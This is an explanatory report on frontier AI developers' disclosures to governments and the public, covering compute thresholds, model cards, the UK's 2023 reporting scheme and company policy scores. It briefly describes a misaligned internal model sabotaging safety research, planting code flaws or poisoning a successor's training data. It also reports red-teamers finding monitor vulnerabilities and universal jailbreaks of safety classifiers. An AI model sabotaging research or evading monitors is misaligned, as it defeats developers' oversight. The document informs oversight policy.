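# What frontier AI developers tell governments and the public about their models, in the UK and internationally

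## Who knows what about a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The company that trains a model, called its developer, also decides when to release it and to whom. The law now requires developers to tell governments and the public some things about their models, and developers have promised to share others. They decide whether to disclose the rest.

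Frontier AI developers know much more about their models than governments or the public do. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government described a "large information asymmetry" between the people who develop frontier systems and those who oversee or use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes much the same gap. It says developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons for this are legitimate. Disclosing details of training data, for instance, can give away intellectual property or make a model easier to attack.

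### A model's life, seen from inside and outside

At the planning stage, a developer decides how much computing power to use, where the chips will be and which data to train on. It also estimates roughly what the finished model will be able to do, partly by extrapolating from small trial models. Outsiders usually see none of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives one commercial reason for this secrecy, which is that just knowing a developer has started a big new training run, well before release, is useful to its competitors.

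During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and can test each one. Its staff are therefore the first to learn that the model has acquired a dangerous skill, and only they know whether they had predicted it. They also know about changes of plan and abandoned versions, which leave little trace in the finished product.

The developer tests versions of the model that few outsiders ever use, including versions without safeguards. Results on those versions indicate what someone could do with the model if they stole it or had a working "jailbreak" (an input that gets a model past its safeguards). The developer also knows how much weight a test result deserves. A low score on a test of hacking ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks that ability if skilled testers spent a month trying to draw it out than if they spent an afternoon, and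 a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

Outsiders probably know least about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own company, often before release. Earlier writers mostly counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition seems better for this purpose, because a model can still harm the training process after it is released to customers. A misaligned or compromised model doing such work could skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the training data of its successor.

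According to Charnock and colleagues, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and that staff experienced a fourfold productivity gain on average. Anthropic also published test results before release. But to judge the risk of internal use, an outsider would also need to know whether such models run for seconds or days without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who in the company has access, and whether anyone has seriously tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

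*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. A legal power to demand documents is little help, because the regulator must first know that there is a system to ask about, as it would after a public release.

Outsiders learn more about a model once it is released. Anyone with an account can try it, and the developer normally publishes a model card or system card, which describes the model's intended uses, test results, limits and risks. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model. The developer still keeps most details of the training data and known weaknesses to itself.

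Once a model is in use, a developer that runs it on its own servers can monitor requests from all its customers for patterns of misuse, while each customer sees only their own requests. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer see most of how it is used.

### General information, specific information and the people who get it

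The UK government distinguished "model-agnostic" information, which concerns the company, from "model-specific" information, which concerns one model. Model-agnostic information includes how a company assesses risk, who inside it can stop a release and what it does after a security breach. Updating it every year or so may be enough. Model-specific information includes a model's training data, computing power and test results, and it goes out of date with the next model. Companies share model-agnostic information with each other more readily because model-specific information is more commercially sensitive.

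A government needs both general information about a company's procedures and test results for its models. If it knows only that the company has a procedure for halting a dangerous release, it can't tell whether the current model came close to triggering it. If it has only test scores, it can't tell who in the company would act on them.

Information about a frontier model can go to governments (regulators, security agencies and public testing bodies), other developers, independent testers, business customers who build products on the model, individual users, and the public, including researchers and journalists. These groups need different things. A hospital that builds a tool on a model needs to know where the model fails and which uses the developer forbids. A security agency may need to know how testers got the model to help with a weapon, but publishing the method would spread it. The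 UK's list of practices therefore suggested that developers share the fullest version with central government and summaries with the public.

Information reaches these people through four channels: a written report to a particular recipient, usually confidential; access to the model or its safeguards; notice of an incident; and publication. A written report depends on the developer's candour and on what the developer has thought to look for. Access depends on these much less, and in two cases it revealed weaknesses that the developers hadn't known about and so couldn't have reported. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave two government testing bodies non-public versions of their classifiers,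 the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The bodies were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no regulatory powers, and its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, then called CAISI. Their testers found ways round the filters, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Publication lets the most people check a claim, but competitors and attackers can read it too. For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish a high-level summary, give the sensitive details to regulators or to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements, and make some facts public after a short delay. They concede that this won't protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the confidential version reveals, but argue that the company benefits from finding such problems early. That argument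 is persuasive for a company that would fix the problem, but less so for one that expects the regulator to stop a project it wants to continue.

### Training compute

Legislators have paid far more attention to training compute than to any other fact about a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that the measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with cost and, on the whole, with capability. A law can therefore use it to identify, before any testing, which models deserve scrutiny.

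For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. If the model goes through the same data twice, D counts it twice. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, 4 × N, which brings the total to 6 × N per token.

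Take an invented model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

C = 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nine times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and just under the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules have used. The developer would have to report on the model in the EU, but perhaps not in the US.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), the formula's estimate stayed close to a fuller count of operations however few parameters were active, and was closer still for larger models. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both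 thresholds, and somebody who knew only its total size would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided that the developer believes its figure is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At half that speed, 20,000 such chips would need about 105 days to train the invented model. Even an outsider who knew the number of chips and the training dates would have to guess the fraction of peak speed achieved. Epoch AI estimates that this is typically between 30% and 50%, so the outsider's answer could range from 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵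 FLOP.

When a developer publishes little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from press reports, the model's scores on public tests and whatever else is available, and grades the estimate for reliability. Its most reliable estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and its speculative ones, which include GPT-4, by a factor of about 31. For the invented model, the larger factor gives a range from about 3 × 10²⁴ to nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too wide to show whether the model crosses either threshold. Even with the smaller factor, it is unclear whether the model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, but its counts include only models that a company has announced and for which an estimate is possible. Estimates of a company's total computing power are also uncertain. Epoch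 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

Developers don't face this uncertainty, but they have to decide which computing power to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that developers leave out versions of a model that they later discarded. The European Commission also excludes failed experiments. But if a developer trains on text that another model generated and that isn't public, the Commission counts the computing power used to generate it, including any samples the developer threw away.

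A more serious problem is that compute predicts capability less well than it used to. Erben and colleagues point to models that perform better when they spend more compute answering a question, and to training data produced by other models. They also found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was the only company with such "reasoning" models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. So compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to ask about, but it is a poor substitute for information from their developers.

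### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of what developers should tell governments often conflate. Suppose a developer's testers find a prompt that gets its model to give dangerous advice about pathogens. Warning other companies before anyone has misused the prompt is information sharing. If somebody later uses it and the harm meets a legal definition of an incident, the developer must notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Meanwhile, its engineers carry out incident response by blocking the prompt, suspending accounts and searching the logs for other cases.

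| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, with no particular trigger | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from company to authority | Varies with the incident |
| Basis | Mostly voluntary, dependent on trust | Mostly a legal duty | Operational need |
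| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing harm |

The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less with each other about weaknesses if doing so automatically creates a duty to report them to a regulator. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports when they are set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause, and that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff to act on the reports.

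The dispute is over whether to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2023 the UK government compiled a list of possible practices, without recommending any particular combination. The list includes reporting near misses to the authorities along with actual incidents, to help anticipate later ones. The Forum says that many near misses will fall short of the threshold for formal reports and that voluntary sharing generally suits them better, since an authority that receives every anomaly may overlook the serious ones. This argument has some merit, but the Forum speaks for companies that would have to file the reports. Its definition of information sharing can include voluntary briefings to governments. However, the agreement its members signed in March 2025 was to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities among themselves,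 and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what the six companies should share with governments. A near miss shared only through this exchange would reach a developer's competitors before it reached any public authority.

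## Documentation written for users, 2018 to early 2023

Standard documentation for AI models was first written for the people who used them. In 2018 a company could buy or download a ready-made model that found faces in photos or screened job applicants, but it usually got little information about where the model failed. Failures often became known only after they affected people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gave her case as one reason why every released model should come with a "model card" of one or two pages.

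"Model Cards for Model Reporting", written mostly by researchers at Google, lists a wide range of intended readers for a model card. They include programmers building a product on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek redress. Policymakers are also on the list, but they would get the same short document as everybody else.

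### What a model card contains

The original proposal has nine parts:

- **Model details:** who made the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions.
- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired this part.
- **Factors:** whatever may change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting.
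- **Metrics:** the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them.
- **Evaluation data:** the data used to test the model.
- **Training data:** the same details for the data it learned from, where the developer can give them.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the test results, separately for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
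- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know, including groups missing from the tests.

The separate results matter because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a test covers 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and a model is right about 98% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a study that found a similar gap in three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photo. The systems were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 33%.

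Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and based their argument on a failed American discrimination suit from 1976. General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers, so the judges saw no discrimination against women or Black people. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, which left Black women with neither job. Similarly, a model might perform fairly well on women and on Black people but badly on Black women.

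### A worked example: the smile detector

One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that decides whether a face in a photo is smiling. Its developers intended it for uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on photos or describing pictures to blind people. They warned against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos had recorded only what a face looked like. The training and test photos came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos.

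The card has four error rates. The counts in this table are invented to show how each rate works. They are for 200 photos of one group, 80 of which show smiling faces. The model finds 74 of those and wrongly labels 10 of the other 120 as smiling.

| Error rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of unsmiling faces that the model calls smiling | 10 / 120 | 0.08 |
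| False negative rate | Share of smiling faces that it misses | 6 / 80 | 0.08 |
| False discovery rate | Share of the faces it calls smiling that aren't | 10 / 84 | 0.12 |
| False omission rate | Share of the faces it calls unsmiling that are smiling | 6 / 116 | 0.05 |

On the real card, all four error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14 with a cutoff score of 0.5, but they varied by age and gender. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and would work best where finding smiles mattered more than ruling them out, such as in an app that picks out fun moments. They suggested further training on pictures of older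 men.

Having all four rates helps because a false discovery rate also depends on what share of the group is smiling. If only 40 of the 200 invented faces were smiling, and the model judged smiling and unsmiling faces as accurately as before, its false discovery rate would rise from 0.12 to about 0.26. A user who saw only that figure might blame the model for a result that was partly due to which photos were in the test.

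The sample card also lacks results by race or skin type, because CelebA had no labels for either. The developers acknowledged that others had found unequal errors across skin types, but the card would not have revealed the kind of failure that Buolamwini found.

The paper's other sample card is for a model that scores online comments for toxicity. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did better. The card measured this with a statistic called Pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that, on a deliberately skewed set of test comments, the statistic could hide known bias. The card's result may still be right, but a developer can fill in a card honestly and still mislead readers by choosing a poor measure.

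Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged such limits. They allowed companies to withhold proprietary training methods and data, and wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

Google also published cards for its own products. Its card for *Face Detection* is addressed to prospective users and covers the kinds of images on which they should expect the model to do well or badly.

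### Datasheets and FactSheets

Two related proposals had appeared slightly earlier in 2018. In one, Gebru and colleagues proposed a document for each dataset, modelled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. A biased dataset can affect every model trained on it, much as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. Their questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and processed, what it should and shouldn't be used for, and who distributes and maintains it. The answers give a model's user information about the cause of a failure, whereas a model card mostly records the failure itself.

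Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread these through the document. They also followed lawyers' advice to replace direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They admitted that datasheets would take time to write and might expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

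Researchers at IBM proposed documenting the whole service that a customer buys. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, pointed out that a translation service might combine several models, and that safe components can make an unsafe system. They modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet also covers security against attack and records which version was running at any time and how the supplier had retrained it.

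In 2018, Arnold and colleagues hoped that FactSheets would reduce the "information asymmetry" between supplier and consumer, a phrase the UK government used about frontier AI five years later. They proposed relying on the market, expecting customers to trust suppliers who published more and competitors to follow. They wanted the scheme to be voluntary at first and expected outside certification, if any, only for the most consequential uses. But they thought suppliers shouldn't choose their own measures and test conditions, since suppliers might pick whichever made the service look good.

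### What developers filled in

Model cards became common on Hugging Face, a website where developers upload models for other people to download. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) examined a sample of 50 cards from the site, along with others from GitHub and from companies. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered the whole site. On 1 October 2022, the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

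The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that indicated a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. They did the same for the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

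So developers usually described how they made a model, but most left out how well it worked and where it failed, which a prospective user most needs to know. Even the 2.0% for environmental impact overstates how often developers reported it themselves, because model-building tools wrote about 85% of those sections automatically. The evaluation sections that existed tended to give one score for a whole test set, without the separate results for different groups that were the main point of the original proposal. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

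A keyword search doesn't distinguish useful sections from token ones, and it may miss a section with unusual wording. But these limits can't fully explain gaps this large. The journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), adds that only 20% of the top 100 cards had every section that Hugging Face recommended, and that limitations sections became less common between 2020 and 2022. Organisations documented their models better than individuals did.

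*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses, but only about 20% had information on interpretability (how to understand what the model is doing). The paper's categories differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much practice has improved.

### Did fuller cards make a difference?

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and an author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. This took about 40 minutes per model and produced an average of nearly 600 words. They uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison they followed 92 similar models that got no new card. Their estimate of the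 effect was a "difference in differences":

effect = (change in downloads with a new card) − (change in downloads without one)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the site's overall growth. They measured each model's downloads relative to its own earlier average so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the results.

Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the November 7 batch and by 2.4% for models without new cards, so the cards had no visible effect. For the 16 models in the later batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

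The researchers described the overall result as a moderate increase and suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. The holiday explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the models without new cards went through the same holiday. A result that appears in 16 models and not in 26 others is weak evidence, and the researchers called for larger randomised studies. The abstract of the journal version doesn't mention the trial.

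Even a clear rise in downloads would not have shown that the cards helped people choose well. Nobody asked users whether they had read the cards, and nobody checked whether they used the models for suitable tasks. A good card should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn that the model doesn't suit their purpose. The trial measured whether documentation makes a model more popular. A rise in popularity would give developers a reason to write documentation, but it would be little evidence that documentation prevents harm.

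### GPT-4 and the end of routine disclosure

Meanwhile, the largest companies were publishing less about how they built their models. Until early 2023, developers disclosed computing requirements and design details when they released large new models, according to Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. OpenAI departed from this practice in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which contains exam scores, test results and a long system card on the model's risks, but no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

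The competitive reason seems to have mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was mainly to stop rivals from quickly copying the model (*With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, 2023). He said safety would become an important reason for secrecy with later, more capable models.

OpenAI published so little about GPT-4 that outsiders had to guess its size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used what was available to estimate the training data at about 28 trillion or about 2 trillion tokens, depending on the assumed design.

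Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final training loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The published graph shows how accurate the prediction was, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI also said it planned to forecast other capabilities before large training runs. A government that had such forecasts could prepare for a model before its release, whereas a model card would arrive too late.

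The secrecy also meant that government officials could no longer read the same technical details as any researcher in published work, and would have to ask for them. But neither of OpenAI's reasons for not publishing the details ruled out giving them to a government that could keep them secret. OpenAI planned to share more with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing".

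In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that developers send the UK government confidential reports on their largest training runs, starting before training began. They noted that these reports would have something in common with model cards.

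## The UK's voluntary reporting scheme of 2023

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK government early access to their models for research and safety purposes. Nobody had yet worked out what this would involve. Mulani and Whittlestone published their proposal for confidential reports the same week. They doubted that early access alone would give the government enough warning.

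### Training run reports

Mulani and Whittlestone interviewed policy researchers, British officials and staff at AI companies, then proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit. The pilot would cover only models that took an exceptional amount of computing power to train or had exceptionally general abilities.

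Part of each report would cover what the model could do. The developer would describe the model's intended uses, give its scores on standard tests and report every evaluation, including tests of whether it could help with hacking or weapon design, or spread copies of itself. The developer would also give the size of the testing effort and say who took part. The rest would cover computing power: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the developer had connected them, where they were and who provided them. Test results would help officials prepare for a particular model, and compute figures from a series of models would help them forecast later ones.

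Developers would report before training, during it, before release and afterwards, giving more detail each time. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the first report at least a month before training, if possible, and another at least a month before release. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier would take about 105 days to train on 20,000 chips, so with a month's notice the government would hear about it at least 135 days before training ended. If the government had only early access, it would have to wait until there was a model to try.

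The proposed team consisted of one policy manager and two technical experts, possibly on loan from other organisations. Only a few trusted officials would see the unredacted reports, and the team would pass recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers. Three people seems very few for this work, although the pilot would have covered only a handful of models.

Mulani and Whittlestone still wanted the government to have early access to models, but as an addition to the reports. The government lacked the skills to run some of the developers' tests, and using a model would not reveal how much computing power had gone into it. They worried about leaks and about companies avoiding tests that might reveal problems. To address the second problem, they proposed giving companies assurances about how the government could use the information, perhaps with some protection from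 liability.

In the same month, Anthropic (2023) recommended to a US government agency that the law should require developers to register large training runs in advance. Each developer would enter details such as the type of model and the computing infrastructure in a confidential registry run by its home country's government. So at least one developer endorsed a legal duty that went beyond the British pilot. But Anthropic is based in the US, so under its proposal the UK would have received nothing directly from Anthropic.

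### The White House commitments of July

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

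The promise on public reports was fairly easy to check, because anyone could see whether a company had released a model without one. The promise to work toward information sharing was much vaguer, and did not commit any company to telling a particular government anything by a set date. Four of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) soon founded the Frontier Model Forum, partly to share information with each other and with governments.

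### The list of 27 October

Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading developers in September 2023 to set out their safety policies, according to the government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 27 October, five days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government published links to their answers, along with its own list of practices, "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety".

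The list had nine headings, called processes. Six came from the White House commitments: testing models, reporting on them, securing them against theft, letting outsiders report flaws, labelling AI-generated material and researching risks. The other three were preventing misuse, controlling training data and responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance how much risk would make the company add safeguards or pause.

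The UK government described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it should not be read as policy that must be enacted. Companies could therefore ignore its section on reporting without breaking any rule. Some developers already published model cards, but the government suggested other reporting practices only for future consideration.

#### General practice and incidents

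Under this scheme, a company would tell governments and other AI companies how it assesses and reduces risk, including which tests it runs on which kinds of models and which outside experts it consults. It would also tell governments who is responsible for decisions at each stage, so they could spot gaps in its procedures.

A company would also report any breach of its own security, and any incident in which an AI system caused substantial harm or came close to it, even if the company had not released the system. An incident report could contain:

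- a description of what happened, where, and when it started and ended
- the people or organisations affected and the harm they suffered
- the models involved
- who was responsible for managing the incident
- how the company could have avoided it

The government wanted companies to report incidents as soon as possible if they pointed to more severe risks, but it set no deadline in hours or days. It also did not define "substantial harm", so each company would decide what to report. Companies could publish brief accounts of incidents with the sensitive details removed.

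#### Before and during training

Before training a model, the developer would give government authorities:

- a broad description of the model's design, training data, intended uses and intended users
- the most computing power it planned to use, with the location and the provider
- evidence from small trial models that the full run would not be unacceptably dangerous
- the dangerous capabilities it expected, and its plans for testing during and after training
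- its risk assessments and safeguards, any experts or affected groups it had consulted, and its reasons for thinking the run safe enough to start

Much of this resembles a training run report. The main addition is the last item, in which the government wanted the developer to justify going ahead. Mulani and Whittlestone asked mostly for facts. An official who found the justification weak could say so, but the scheme was voluntary, so the developer could start training anyway.

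During training, the developer would update the authorities each time it tested the unfinished model. It would report any new dangerous capabilities and whether it had expected them, as well as significant changes to its plans. It would also report outside events that changed the risk, such as the release of another AI tool that the model could use.

Under the heading of capability scaling, the government also suggested that a developer inform authorities when a model reached a risk threshold the company had set in advance. The developer would inform them again before release, after adding safeguards and reassessing the remaining risk.

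#### At release

When it released the model, the developer would give the government a much fuller account, including details of the training data, the model's biases and limits, and what the model could do with and without its safeguards. The developer would also explain how it planned to watch for problems after release.

The test results would come with information to help readers judge them: how long the testing took, who did it, how independent the testers were, how much access they had and what the tests might have missed.

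Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed a report a month before release, but the government asked for most of this information only "at the point of deployment". It suggested earlier notice for models that had crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds. For any other model, officials might receive the full account on the day of its release.

#### Who gets what

Developers would give governments the full version and give the public summaries, and they could send the most sensitive parts directly to security agencies. Independent testers might need much of the same material, but developers would decide this case by case. Other developers would get lessons from testing, risk assessments and incidents. Business customers would get the information they needed to use the model safely, including which uses the developer's terms forbid.

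Developers would remove commercially sensitive details from public reports, along with anything that exposed a model's weaknesses or helped to spread dangerous capabilities. The government allowed them to publish a weakness if doing so would reduce the risk enough. It also accepted that companies might withhold some information from everyone, including governments, but suggested that they adopt a policy for such decisions, perhaps with a panel of independent experts to oversee it.

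Officials could pass commercial information on to the industry in combined or anonymous form, but removing a company's name would often not hide whose information it was, because there are only six or seven frontier developers and most of them follow each other closely. The approach might work in an industry with dozens of companies.

The government was also still considering which institutions should receive the reports, and referred to them throughout as "relevant government authorities". It acknowledged that this uncertainty limited what companies could share, even when sharing was desirable.

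### One model through the three stages

Suppose the developer of the invented trillion-parameter model follows every suggestion. Based on its small trial models, it predicts that the full model will have modest hacking skill. But halfway through training, tests show that the model is far better at finding software flaws than the developer predicted. The developer finishes training, adds filters that block most hacking requests, and sells access to the model, which runs on the developer's own servers.

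| Recipient | Before training | During training | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Planned compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the chips are and who provides them, the forecast of modest hacking skill, and the case for going ahead | The hacking results, the fact that they exceeded the forecast, and any change of plan | Details of training data, test results with and without the filters, known weaknesses and monitoring plans |
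| Another developer | Nothing about this model | Perhaps a general warning that small trial models can underestimate hacking skill | Highlights and lessons from the tests, without commercial details |
| Business customer | Nothing | Nothing | Forbidden uses, advice on safe use and the model's limits |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing | A model card with the model's purpose, main risks and summary test results |

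The customer and the public would probably not learn that the forecast had failed. The model card might correctly describe the model as skilled at hacking and its filters as effective. But people need to know about the failed forecast to judge the company's assurances about its next model, and only the government could expect to be told about it.

The government would still be relying on the developer's candour. To address this, the paper suggested, as a separate process, that developers let independent testers examine models before release, including versions without safeguards, and give them enough time to do it properly. Companies could adopt the reporting practices without the testing ones, which would have left officials with little way to check what they read.

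### What the companies promised

The UK government linked to policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their answers on model reporting covered public documents more than confidential reports to governments.

Google DeepMind (2023) agreed that sharing information about a model's capabilities and risks was "critical". It pointed to the model cards it had published for earlier models such as Gopher, and wrote that it was looking for more information to include in the cards for frontier models. It thought companies might eventually write separate cards for internal and public use. Business customers using its models through Google Cloud already received documentation on the models' limits and how to use them safely.

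In its answer on model reporting, Google DeepMind did not offer governments any reports before or during training. Elsewhere in its response, it wrote that it was considering "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" for riskier future models, but did not name them. It was also working with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce to give selected researchers access to models, a step towards keeping its June promise.

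OpenAI (2023), in a response it later reworded, discussed only system cards in the section on model reporting. It had published two before the White House commitments, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and two since, for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to interpret images. It did not mention reports to governments in that section. In another section, it described a working group in the Frontier Model Forum that would let AI companies confidentially warn each other about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

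Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) answered under all nine headings. Anthropic had sent its answers to the government in a letter dated 5 October, about three weeks before the government published its list, so they responded to the government's questions rather than to the finished list. The government had consulted companies while drafting the list, so Anthropic may have known roughly what it would contain.

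### Scoring the answers

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the policies with the government's list. The review, led from Cambridge, used 15 scorers, including specialists in AI safety, regulation and forecasting. The team counted 42 practices on the list and gave a company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked every score.

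| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Control of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy still unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Short answers, with gaps on model reporting |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

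The reviewers specifically noted that none of the six companies did particularly well at sharing information with governments. Even Anthropic needed to share more with government authorities and outside auditors. Amazon did not mention model cards in its policy, consider sharing more with governments, or commit to outside audits.

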